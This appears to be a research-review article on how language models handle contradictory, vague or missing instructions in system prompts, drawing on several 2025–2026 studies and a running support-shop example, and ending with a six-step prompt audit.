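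| Model | Silent replies without the guiding prompt | Silent replies with it | False alarms with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 4% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 4% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 18% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 16% | 22% |

The guiding prompt nearly ended silent resolution in the two OpenAI models and greatly reduced it in the two Claude models. However, all four began to report conflicts in consistent instructions, which none of them had done before. Some of these false alarms might be joint conflicts that the annotators missed, but such misses are unlikely to explain rates as high as 53%.

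The share of needless questions depends on how common real conflicts are. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 instructions contain one. At GPT-4o's rates, the model would ask for clarification on 96 of those and on 360 of the 900 consistent instructions, so about four in five of its questions would be needless. In the shop's prompt, the guiding text would also make R8, the rule against needless questions, much harder to follow.

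A prompt that asked the model to complete the task and add a line about any conflict it found might work better, because a false alarm would give the user one more line to read instead of delaying them. He and colleagues didn't test that version.

### Which instruction wins?

He et al. tested whether order matters when instructions conflict over content, keywords or phrases. For each type of conflict, they took 100 instructions and placed a contradicting constraint either before or after the original one. GPT-4o judged which constraint the reply satisfied, and its judgments matched human labels in 90 of 100 cases.

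Compliance with the original constraint dropped substantially when a contradicting one was present, though some drop is inevitable. The effect of order is more useful to a prompt author, because each constraint was more likely to be followed when it came later. This is only a tendency. In the email example, GPT-4o kept the earlier opening and left out the apology.

Laddha and colleagues found the reverse. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either, depending on the model. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%.

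Another experiment put two conflicting lines in the system message, which makes it the closest of these tests to a system prompt that contradicts itself. Models followed the second line only 11% to 36% of the time. Position may not be the only reason, because the first line was labelled "Operator policy" and the second "Repository configuration", and a model might treat the operator's policy as more important.

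The two studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why their results diverge. The study by He and colleagues used long writing tasks, and a contradiction at the end of a long request may look like a correction. Laddha and colleagues used one-line instructions and different models. Until somebody varies these factors one at a time, prompt writers can't rely on putting an important rule first or last to ensure that a model follows it.

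Order can also matter for one pair of instructions and not for another. Across all the personas in the study by Lee and colleagues, the one that came first won 52.5% of the replies that leaned either way, which is almost no advantage. But when a bold risk-taker was paired with a cautious risk-avoider, the average score was −0.55 (towards risk) with the risk-taker first and +0.09 (slightly towards caution) with the risk-taker second. For the pair that set exact figures against plain language, the average hardly changed with order.

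Wording had a clearer effect on the form of the reply. Lee and colleagues combined the same two personas in three ways: "both A and B", "As A … As B …", and a single description with both sets of traits but no names. On average, about 28% of replies would have to change category (one-sided, blended, split and so on) for one version's mix to match another's, compared with 3% for simple paraphrases of "both A and B". The "As A … As B …" version produced more replies that answered from each side in turn, and the version without names produced more one-sided ones. The average lean changed much less, so rewording a prompt could make replies look more balanced without reducing their lean.

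Models also differ in how they resolve the same conflict. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models on 41 pairs of conflicting rules, with one rule in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. Every model followed the rules more than 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When the rules conflicted, compliance with the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the most compliant model. More authoritative wording in the system prompt raised compliance by 27 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b and had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

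Koo, Kim and Lim (2026), in *I Know, but I Don’t Know!*, found a similar spread when a stored fact about the user conflicted with the conversation. For instance, a system prompt might record that the user likes playing with dolls, and the user then says the opposite. Their scores for single exchanges imply that ChatGPT went along with the user about 82% of the time and Claude 3.5 about 48%. Going along with the user is arguably right here, since people know their own tastes. In this test too, models rarely avoided the choice or mixed up the two versions.

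A model's settings can also affect which instruction it follows. When Laddha and colleagues turned on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, the share of responses that followed the first of two conflicting lines in a single message fell from 87% to 73%.

### Why silent resolution makes a product unreliable

Suppose the shop's model refunds upset customers without approval 70% of the time. If each reply is an independent draw, two customers who send the same message have a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) of being treated differently. This is an inference about sampling, the random choice among likely next words that most products use, and the studies above don't directly confirm it. He and colleagues set that randomness to zero. Lee and colleagues and Laddha and colleagues sampled several replies to each prompt but pooled them in their main results.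 A pooled rate of 70% could come from a model that gives mixed replies to every prompt, or from one that consistently refunds some products, such as the kettle, but not others, such as the toaster.

The evidence for the effects of order, wording and choice of model is more direct, although the size and even the direction of the order effect vary. It is reasonable to infer that a seemingly harmless edit, such as moving R5 above R4, or a switch to a new model could change who gets a refund. But these are laboratory comparisons, and none of these researchers checked whether a deployed product's behaviour changed in this way after an edit or an upgrade.

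In each case, the shop would get no warning, because the reply is fluent, the refund goes through, and the software reports no error. A validator for R4 would catch the unapproved refund, but it wouldn't show that R5 had caused it. Models also break rules when there is no conflict. Across the 15 models Vasileva tested, about 29% of replies failed even when the prompt contained a single constraint. A developer who sees an unapproved refund could easily treat it as one of these ordinary failures and rewrite R4 in capital letters without changing R5.

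## What happens when an instruction is vague or missing?

Models often meet a requirement that the prompt omits, because many requirements describe what models do by default. This default behaviour is less reliable than compliance with a written rule, and an edit elsewhere in the prompt or a model update can change it. There is less evidence on vague wording. In one large set of programming problems, vaguer descriptions turned wrong solutions into right ones about as often as the reverse.

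### Leaving a requirement out

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of omissions on three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task they compiled 20 requirements that a developer might care about. Twenty-one of the 60 came from published prompts, and GPT-4o suggested the other 39, either by brainstorming or by looking for faults in the outputs of smaller models. The researchers kept any requirement that at least one of three annotators considered important.

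Each test prompt stated ten of a task's 20 requirements and omitted the rest. The researchers arranged the requirements in a circle and used ten consecutive ones for each prompt, so that each requirement appeared in ten prompts and was missing from ten. They could then compare how often a model met a requirement when the prompt stated it and when a similarly complex prompt didn't. The models were GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, all released in 2024 or early 2025.

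Scripts validated some requirements and a judging model validated the rest. One person checked 1,095 of the verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them. Relying on one person is a weakness for vague requirements such as "clear and engaging".

Omitting a requirement reduced compliance by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by as much as 93.1 points. Yet in 41.1% of cases the models still met the omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. This share varied a great deal with the kind of requirement:

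| Kind of requirement | Met at least 98% of the time when omitted |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every input | 53.2% |
| Conditional | 22.9% |
| From published prompts | 65.2% |
| From brainstorming | 40.0% |
| From faults in model outputs | 21.5% |

Models are good at guessing format requirements, such as starting with a summary, probably because their training encourages these habits. The 70.7% figure is rough, though, because only five of the 60 requirements concern format. Conditional requirements, such as warning a traveller about weather that could affect their plans, are much harder to guess. The 22.9% figure may be too high, because the validators counted a conditional requirement as met whenever it didn't apply. For example, a travel assistant that never mentions visas would be counted as meeting a visa requirement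 on every domestic trip.

The low figure for requirements that came from faults in model outputs is unsurprising, since GPT-4o proposed them after seeing models miss something. Models would have followed many of the 21 requirements from published prompts without being told, and only three of those were conditional. Developers may be writing instructions for things the model does by default while overlooking special cases, but this is tentative because the requirements came from just three prompts.

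Yang and colleagues repeated the test on health advice and lesson plans. The models met stated requirements 83.6% of the time and omitted ones 59.5% of the time, a similar gap, but the share of omitted requirements that they almost always met was only 25.1%. The earlier 41.1% therefore depends heavily on which tasks and requirements the researchers chose and is not a general rate at which models fill gaps.

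### How prompt edits and model updates change the guesses

A model that correctly guesses an omitted requirement with one prompt may not do so with another. Yang and colleagues calculated how much compliance with each omitted requirement varied across the prompts that left it out. The standard deviation averaged 8.9 percentage points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements.

Some of the variation in compliance with stated requirements came from conflicts between them, so the researchers dropped every requirement whose compliance fell by more than 5% when the prompt also stated another. The standard deviation for stated requirements was then only 0.8 points. For omitted requirements, it was 7.9 points in the paper's main text and 7.1 in the appendix. Compliance with an omitted requirement therefore varied about nine to ten times as much, even though nothing in the prompt was known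 to conflict with it.

The shop's assistant has no rule about which language to reply in. It might answer French customers in French 95% of the time, but only 80% of the time after the shop rewrites its refund rules.

Model updates have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama-3-70B. Compliance usually stayed the same or improved after an update, but it got worse in 22.9% of cases. Drops of more than 20% affected 5.9% of omitted requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. In the two extra tasks, the rates were 4.3% for omitted requirements and 2.3% for stated ones. For example, when OpenAI replaced the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the August version, the model became 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim.

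These updates are now two years old, and newer models may have different defaults. But a developer has no particular reason to expect a default to survive an update, since the model's maker may not know that anyone relies on it. A written rule at least gives the next version an instruction to follow. However, models follow each rule less reliably as the list grows, so Yang and colleagues also tried optimisers that choose which requirements to state.

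### Why developers overlook missing rules

A developer usually finds out about a missing rule by seeing a bad reply. Yang and colleagues estimate how many replies someone has to read for this to happen. Let *r* be the chance that the requirement applies to an input, *v* the chance that the model then violates it, and *n* the chance that the reader notices. If the replies are independent, the number needed to spot the gap with probability *s* is:

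*N* = log(1 − *s*) / log(1 − *r · v · n*)

Suppose a requirement applies to 20% of inputs, the model violates it in half of those cases, and a reader catches every violation. The reader then needs to check 29 replies for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, which is tedious but feasible. If only 2% of the shop's customers write in French and the assistant answers half of them in English, the shop would have to read 299 replies for the same chance, and do so again after each change to the prompt or the model. Writing a few test messages in French would be much quicker, but only someone who had already thought of French speakers would do it.

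### Vaguer wording in programming problems

Yang and colleagues removed whole requirements, so their results don't show what happens when a requirement stays in the prompt but is worded vaguely. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested vaguer wording and omission separately on programming problems.

They took the problems from two collections. HumanEval has 164 short ones, each with a function name and a brief description. LiveCodeBench supplied 1,055 competition problems, which have a longer description along with explicit constraints, worked examples and a specified input format. GPT-5 mini rewrote the problems in three ways: it replaced precise words with broader ones, removed a single constraint, or added typos and formatting noise. Ten models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote one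 solution to each version, and automatic tests decided whether it was correct. The share of correct solutions changed by these average amounts, in percentage points:

| Change to the problem | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Broader words | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| One constraint removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Typos and formatting noise | −1.5 | −0.4 |

Akli and colleagues attribute the difference to repetition. A LiveCodeBench problem often gives the same information in several places, so a model can recover what one passage has lost. In one problem, the task is to find the smallest possible sum of an array of "distinct positive integers" that meets a further condition. With "distinct positive" removed, the worked examples still include an array of two numbers whose smallest sum is 3. That answer is correct only if the numbers have to be 1 and 2, so a model can still infer the missing constraint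 from the example.

The LiveCodeBench averages understate the harm done by vague or missing instructions, because several of the models solved fewer than one problem in six to begin with and had few correct answers to lose. GPT-5 mini, the strongest model, fell from 52.5% to 48.5% when a constraint was missing.

This experiment is also only a partial test of vagueness, because many of the rewrites are closer to paraphrases. In one HumanEval problem, the function "intersperse" became "place_between" and its "delimeter" (the original's spelling) became "filler". For one small model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, new function and variable names accounted for 9.1 of the 12.2 points it lost. A more direct test for a system prompt would compare "keep it brief" with "use at most 100 words", change nothing else, and measure how much reply length varies.

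### When a less precise description helps

The average change on LiveCodeBench was tiny, but many individual solutions changed. Broader wording fixed an average of 41 solutions per model and broke 43. On HumanEval, it fixed about 8 and broke about 20. Removing a constraint broke more solutions than it fixed in both collections, with 39 broken and 29 fixed per model on LiveCodeBench, and 24 broken and 5 fixed on HumanEval.

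Akli and colleagues explain the improvements by arguing that some words cue a memorised solution, which may be wrong for the problem. In one problem, people can exchange countries' currencies in a chain, and the task is to find the largest possible amount of the last currency. With the original wording, a model worked backwards along the chain and missed money that should have carried forward. When "countries" became "entities" and "currency" became "resource", it worked forwards and got the right answer. The researchers suggest that "currency" had prompted a method associated with financial conversions.

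Constraints can also act as cues. In a problem about the shortest route between cities, the prompt included an upper limit on road lengths and a warning about overflow, an error that occurs when a number is too large for the computer to store. The model used a shortcut that works only when all the roads meet at a single city. Without the limit, it chose a correct general method.

To see how common such cues were, the researchers read the 52 solutions that broader wording had fixed for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They attributed 27% of the fixes to new variable names and 27% to more general terminology. For Claude Sonnet 4, they examined 54 solutions that were fixed by removing a constraint. They concluded that the constraint had led the model to read the input in the wrong format in 39% of these and to use the wrong algorithm in 35%.

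These explanations are plausible, but the researchers arrived at them by comparing prompts and programs after the fact. Each model wrote only one solution per version, so some improvements may be luck. The study's totals imply that typos and formatting noise fixed 296 solutions on LiveCodeBench across the ten models, while removing a constraint fixed 294. Typos are very unlikely to have removed a misleading constraint, so it seems that almost any change to a problem can turn some borderline failures into successes.

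Akli and colleagues put more weight on problems that improved for several models. Broader words fixed 69 problems for at least two models, and removing a constraint fixed 27. On 47 of these 96, no model got worse. The counts of 69 and 27 are close to what chance would produce, so they are weak evidence of a shared cause. If each model's improvements had fallen on random problems, about 58 would be expected to improve for two or more models with broader words, and about 31 with a constraint removed. The researchers call the study exploratory and say that controlled experiments are needed to confirm the cause. One such experiment would restore only the word "currency" and generate many solutions with and without it.

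The study supports removing words that bring in irrelevant associations, but it is a poor argument for vagueness in general. Its programming problems each have a correct answer, which the tests define, and worked examples that help the model find it. R6, the shop's rule to be "friendly but professional", has neither. Adding two or three sample replies to the prompt might provide some of the repetition that protected the LiveCodeBench problems, although Akli and colleagues didn't test that kind of prompt.

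### Guessing or asking

A model that notices a gap in its instructions could ask about it, but Yang and colleagues cite several studies that found models struggle to detect ambiguity in users' requests, including a 2025 study of coding agents by Vijayvargiya and others. Akli and colleagues describe ClarifyGPT, a 2024 method that increased the share of correct solutions by detecting ambiguous programming requirements and asking targeted questions.

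Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that guessing is a rational result of how companies train models. Training rewards helpful replies and often penalises evasive ones, so a model given an incomplete request assumes what a typical user would want and gives a provisional answer. Users also tend to expect an immediate answer rather than a series of questions.

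Whether that is a good policy depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. If a customer asks when the shop is open without giving a day, the assistant can list the hours for the whole week, and nobody minds. If she asks for a refund on "the kettle" and has bought two, a wrong guess means the shop refunds the wrong amount. Asking is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs the inconvenience of the question. R7 and R8 would both be easier to follow if the shop listed the actions that are hard to undo.

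### When the details arrive one at a time

Users often supply missing details over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can cope with this. The first version, released in May 2025, covered 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Laban and colleagues took about 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code, solving arithmetic problems and summarising documents, and split each into pieces. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o mini, revealed at most one piece per message. In their example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. The simulated user mentions the melting last. A model that answers before then will say three hours, but the correct answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every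 hour.

Models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received the complete original. Dividing and rewording the instruction caused little of this drop, since models scored about 95% as well as with the original when they received all the pieces in a single message. The scoring favoured the conversations, because the model could answer after each message and the researchers counted its best attempt.

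Most of the damage was to reliability. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared the 90th percentile of the scores, which measures how well the model does on a good run, with the 10th. The 90th percentile fell by about 16%, but the gap between the two more than doubled, to around 50 points on a 100-point scale. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two messages were enough to cause the problem.

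The researchers attribute the failures partly to models proposing full answers before they had the details, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relying too heavily on those answers when new information arrived. Repeating the information helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the information in its first message, 59.1 when the pieces arrived one at a time, and 76.6 when a last message restated all the pieces. That last message gave the model everything it needed, so its earlier answers probably lowered its score.

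A developer can't easily fix this with another rule. Warning the model in the system prompt that the user might give incomplete information over several messages improved performance by only about 1%. Reducing the randomness of the replies to its lowest setting didn't solve the problem either. Laban and colleagues suggest that users start a new conversation with everything they have asked for in one message, but this doesn't help the shop much if its assistant has already refunded the wrong kettle.

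The 39% may not apply to real conversations or to other kinds of task. Real users may notice a wrong assumption and correct it, which the simulated user wasn't designed to do. They may also change their minds or leave out a detail altogether, and Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than their simulations. All the tasks were in English, and none involved open-ended writing.

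Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026) reports that Laban's team found a 33% drop in models from GPT-5 onward, though some lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The article presents this as an improvement from 39%, but the two figures have different baselines. The 33% is measured against giving the model all the pieces in one message, and the 39% against giving it the original instruction. Against the newer baseline, the 2025 drop works out at about 36%, so the improvement is closer to three points than six.

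Researchers disagree on whether training can close the gap. Liu and colleagues argue that neither larger models nor better training alone can do so, because the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the user's intention. They propose a second model that rewrites the conversation as a complete instruction, using what it has learned from the user's past conversations. Their argument is convincing for an early message, when nobody could know about the melting snowballs, but less so for the end of these test conversations, when the simulated user has revealed every piece.

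Two training experiments also count against it. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) reports better results after training that rewarded models for correct answers and for holding back when they couldn't yet answer. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to wait while details were missing, then answer as it would have if given everything at once. The model's accuracy on the split instructions rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The test sets have only about 100 instructions per task, but the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. For a small model, at least, much of the loss seems to come from answering too soon, which training can change.

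## Does a contradiction harm the rest of the task, or is the prompt just too long?

Models follow each rule less reliably as the number of rules in a prompt grows, even when none conflict. A contradiction may also make a model do the rest of the task worse, as OpenAI has warned, but there is much less evidence for this.

Suppose the shop's assistant refunds an upset customer and leaves out one of the four warnings that R2 requires. R4 and R5 conflict over whether to pay the refund, but neither concerns warnings. One explanation is distraction, where trying to reconcile R4 and R5 causes the model to miss part of R2. Another is overload, where the model has too many rules to follow and would have dropped a warning even without R5.

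If distraction is the problem, the shop can fix the conflict and keep its long prompt. But if the problem is overload, the shop also has to cut some rules to bring back the missing warning.

### OpenAI's claim about wasted reasoning

The best-known statement of the distraction explanation is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, written for the model released in August 2025. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so before it replies, it works through the problem in text made up of reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI warns that contradictory or vague instructions can do more damage to GPT-5 than to other models, because it spends reasoning tokens "searching for a way to reconcile the contradictions" instead of picking one instruction at random. The comparison is a little loose, since the models that Laddha and colleagues tested showed clear preferences rather than choosing at random.

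The guide's example is a prompt for "CareFlow Assistant", which schedules medical appointments. OpenAI identifies two conflicts in it:

- *Consent.* One rule forbids scheduling an appointment without the patient's explicit consent in the chart. Another tells the assistant to give urgent cases the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient first.
- *Emergencies.* One rule requires the assistant to look up the patient's profile before doing anything else. Another tells it to direct patients with highly urgent symptoms to call 911 immediately.

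Both conflicts arise only under certain conditions, so a test with a patient who wants a routine check-up would miss them. OpenAI fixes the emergency conflict by adding an explicit exception to skip the lookup and go straight to the 911 advice. For the consent conflict, it has the assistant assign the slot "after informing the patient", which is an incomplete fix because a patient can be informed without consenting. Another instruction is to hold a slot tentatively when consent is unknown, which helps only if a held slot doesn't count as an appointment.

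According to OpenAI, resolving these conflicts makes GPT-5's reasoning more efficient, and early users who removed contradictions from their prompts saw large improvements. The guide gives no token counts, success rates or comparison with an earlier model to support either claim. The warning still deserves some weight because OpenAI is well placed to notice such an effect in its own model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding*, a short tip sheet, repeats the warning, particularly for rule files such as AGENTS.md, but also gives no data.

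OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* (2026) makes a milder version of the claim. It warns developers that setting the model to put more effort into reasoning can lead to overthinking or worse output when instructions conflict. It gives the same warning about tasks with no clear stopping point and about unrestricted access to tools, so contradictions are only one of several suspected causes.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Prompt Migration and Improvement using the new prompt optimizer* describes a before-and-after test that involves contradictions. GPT-5 wrote 30 Python scripts from each of two prompts that asked for a script to find the most frequent words in a text. The original prompt contained many mixed signals, such as telling the model to avoid global state but also to "expose a convenient global", and asking for exact results while permitting approximate methods. OpenAI's optimiser, a tool that rewrites prompts,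 produced the other prompt.

Every script from both prompts gave the exact answer. Scripts from the rewritten prompt ran in 7.0 seconds on average, down from 7.9, and their peak memory use was 578 KB, down from 3,626 KB. These gains are weak evidence that the original prompt distracted the model, because the times are for running the finished scripts, and OpenAI doesn't report how long GPT-5 spent reasoning. The rewritten prompt also contained detailed advice on saving memory and a worked solution to the same task, either of which could explain the improvement. The perfect scores don't rule out distraction either, because the task may have been too easy to reveal it.

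### Compliance falls as rules are added

Overload is easier to test, because researchers can vary the number of rules while keeping the task the same. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues built test sets for this in *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), with up to ten rules for a piece of writing and up to six for a program. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B prompts that stated 1, 5, 10 or 19 of a task's 20 requirements.

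When a prompt stated a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B.

Those averages understate the problem for a developer who needs every rule followed. With 19 rules in the prompt, a reply would break 0.25 of them on average at 98.7% compliance and almost three at 85.0%. If violations were independent, the share of replies following all 19 rules would fall from 78% (0.987¹⁹) to about 5% (0.85¹⁹). Violations probably cluster in the harder inputs, so the true share is likely higher than 5%, but many replies would still break at least one rule.

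Some of this loss came from conflicts. For example, Yang and colleagues found that making a product description easy to skim conflicted with other formatting requirements. But a direct contradiction between two rules forces only one violation per reply, so each prompt would need two or three contradictions to account for GPT-4o's decline. Many of the requirements that the models followed less often also had no obvious conflict with the others. GPT-4o's compliance with a requirement to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3%, and Llama's compliance with a requirement to mention transport options fell by 63.9%.

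Yang and colleagues attribute these losses to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once. This is the most natural reading, but the steep drops on particular requirements suggest that a more specific cause may also be involved. For instance, a rule that favours short answers would leave less room for analogies without strictly contradicting a request for them. The known conflicts might also have made the models worse at following other requirements, but this experiment can't show whether they did.

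A test with hundreds of simple rules avoids that problem. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models from seven providers to write a business report that included up to 500 given keywords. The rules didn't contradict each other, since including one keyword doesn't prevent a model from including another. With 500 keywords, the best model still followed only 68% of the instructions. This is the clearest evidence for overload, because distraction by contradictions can't explain the result.

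That result dates from July 2025 and is probably out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a 2026 rerun and reports roughly a tenfold improvement within a year. Accuracy can't rise tenfold from 68%, so the claim presumably refers to the number of instructions a model can handle. Arize sells tools for testing AI products, and its blog post is not peer-reviewed, but a large improvement on this test is believable.

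Keyword rules are about the simplest a prompt can contain, though, and progress on them may not carry over to rules about tone, judgment or refunds. Vasileva tested newer models with varying numbers of simultaneous constraints and still concluded in 2026 that models can follow instructions "but not many at once".

### More words or more rules?

Making a prompt longer seems to matter less than adding rules to it. Yang and colleagues ran 60 prompts, each with 19 requirements, through OpenAI's optimiser. The prompts more than doubled in length for two of the three tasks and quadrupled for the third, but Llama-3.3-70B's average compliance changed by two percentage points at most. The rewriting may have made the prompts clearer, which could have hidden some harm from the extra length.

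A longer prompt sometimes works much better. In another of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 mini answered questions, some misspelled or incomplete, about financial documents. The optimiser expanded a three-sentence prompt to a few hundred words, adding ranked priorities and instructions for unclear questions. The share of perfect scores for handling flawed questions and documents rose from 32% to 54%.

Removing rules can help too. Yang and colleagues wrote a program that searched for the best subset of requirements to include in a prompt. It scored each subset by how well the model met all the requirements, including the omitted ones. The chosen prompts were a little over half the length of the originals, and average compliance rose by 3.8 points.

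Having fewer rules seems to have helped, but the gains were uneven: 8.7 points for product descriptions, 1.9 for explaining code and 0.7 for travel advice. Product descriptions were also the task with the known formatting conflict, so some of the improvement may have come from dropping one side of that conflict. The experiment can't separate that effect from the benefit of having fewer rules.

### What rule files do to coding agents

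The tests so far measure whether a model follows its rules. A developer may care more about whether the model completes the job, and at what cost. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues tested this for coding agents in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), first released in February. They gathered 138 programming tasks from projects whose developers had written a rule file, and had agents attempt them with no file, with a file that a language model had generated, and with the developers' own file:

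| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

The developers' files raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4 percentage points on average, mostly because of Qwen3-30B-Coder, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size. Generated files lowered the share slightly, both on these tasks and on SWE-bench, an established set of tasks from popular projects, but that decline wasn't statistically significant either.

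Generated files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the 138 new tasks, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%. GPT-5.2 also used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens with generated files and 20% more with the developers' files, while GPT-5.1 mini used 10% more with generated files and 2% more with the developers' files.

OpenAI's claim predicts that contradictory instructions lead to longer reasoning, but Gloaguen and colleagues didn't compare contradictory files with consistent ones. Their results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the agents followed the files' instructions to do extra work. Agents with a rule file ran more tests and read more files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

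When the researchers removed the instructions about testing from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost fell by 21% on the new tasks and by 16% on SWE-bench, with no significant change in the share of tasks solved. Those instructions had raised the cost because the agent followed them, not because they distracted or overloaded it. The study offers little evidence of overload, since the agents generally followed the instructions in the files and longer files didn't lead to clearly worse results.

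An earlier version of the paper's abstract concluded that unnecessary requirements can make tasks harder. The current abstract omits this, but the paper still offers it as a hypothesis to explain the longer reasoning. The evidence that these requirements make tasks more expensive is clearer than the evidence that they make them harder, because success rates barely changed.

In a smaller study of newer models, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on up to 17 tasks from three projects, with three attempts per condition. Claude passed 53.3% of its runs without a rule file and 55.6% with one, while GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. With so few tasks, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference, so it can't rule out a modest benefit or harm. It is also a poor test of contradictions, because Khatri chose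 projects with well-written files and no competing sets of instructions.

Khatri's study does show that a rule can save effort. In one project, the file included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished in about 23% less time. Only five tasks came from that project, and GPT-5.5 showed no similar saving, but the warning is a plausible reason for Claude to run the full set less often.

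### How OpenAI's advice changed

OpenAI's 2025 advice was mainly to repair the prompt. The GPT-5 guide tells developers to review their prompts for poorly worded instructions, and it supplies many blocks of text to add. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (November 2025) still recommends checking for conflicts, but it describes the newer model as using far fewer tokens on easy inputs and doesn't repeat the claim about wasted reasoning.

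For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends starting again with the smallest prompt that still does what the product requires. It says older models needed detailed guidance to stay on track, but the same guidance can make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical or stop it from finding a better approach. It also suggests keeping words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules that have no exceptions.

The advice for GPT-6.2 is narrower. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers moving from an older model to revisit instructions like "be concise", because GPT-6.2 Astra already writes more concisely by default. OpenAI doesn't ask for shorter prompts in general, and several of its suggested additions are a paragraph or longer.

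An instruction written for an earlier model can cause trouble without contradicting anything else in the prompt. The GPT-5 guide describes how Cursor, a code editor, had told earlier models to "Be THOROUGH" when gathering information. GPT-5 was already thorough, so on small tasks it searched repeatedly when it could have answered from its own knowledge. After Cursor softened the wording, the model made better decisions about when to search. The original instruction was consistent with the rest of the prompt and became a problem only because the model had changed, so an audit for contradictions would have missed it.

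None of these guides includes an experiment that compares a long inherited prompt with a short new one. Even if the short prompt did better, the result wouldn't show whether distraction or overload was responsible, because starting again removes conflicts, reduces the number of rules and discards outdated instructions all at once. Separating the causes requires comparing prompts that have the same number of rules, where only some of the prompts contain conflicts.

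Cutting rules is also risky, because models meet a requirement less reliably when the prompt omits it. The shop could probably delete "be friendly" if the model is friendly anyway, but it can't safely drop R4 just to shorten the prompt. Adding "R4 holds even when the customer is upset" would lengthen the prompt slightly but remove a conflict that forces the assistant to break a rule, no matter how few other rules the prompt contains.

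## How can contradictions be found by reading the prompt?

A reader can find many contradictions by listing a prompt's rules and comparing the ones that can apply at the same time. Language models can do much of the comparing, but they also flag many rules that don't conflict, so somebody has to review the results. Logic solvers compare rules more reliably, as long as the rules are translated into logic correctly.

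### An audit in six steps

A static audit needs only the prompt and a spreadsheet:

1. *Collect the full text.* This means everything the model receives, including tool descriptions, sample replies and anything that software inserts.
2. *Split the text into single rules.* A sentence such as "reply briefly and never mention competitors" contains two.
3. *Label each rule* with its trigger, its demand (what the output has to do or avoid) and its strength, which is "must", "must not" or "should".
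4. *Compare every two rules whose triggers can coincide.* The reader tries to write one output that satisfies both. If that is impossible, the reader records an input that triggers both.
5. *Look for joint conflicts* among three or more rules that limit the same thing, such as length or payments.
6. *List the undefined words*, and ask two people to apply each one to a few borderline cases.

The strength labels help separate contradictions from tensions. A "must" and a "must not" about the same action conflict outright, while a "should" normally leaves room for exceptions. Using the labels to skip comparing some pairs of instructions is riskier, because even two prohibitions can conflict. For example, "never reply in English" and "never reply in any other language" together rule out every reply.

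### Auditing the shop's prompt

The labels for the support assistant's eight rules look like this:

| Rule | Trigger | Strength | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Every reply | Must | Use at most three sentences |
| R2 | Refund replies | Must | Give four warnings |
| R3 | Replies with warnings | Must | Put each warning in its own sentence |
| R4 | No manager's approval | Must not | Refund |
| R5 | Upset customer | Must | Refund at once |
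| R6 | Every reply | Must | Be friendly but professional |
| R7 | Unclear request | Must | Ask before acting |
| R8 | Every reply | Must not | Ask needless questions |

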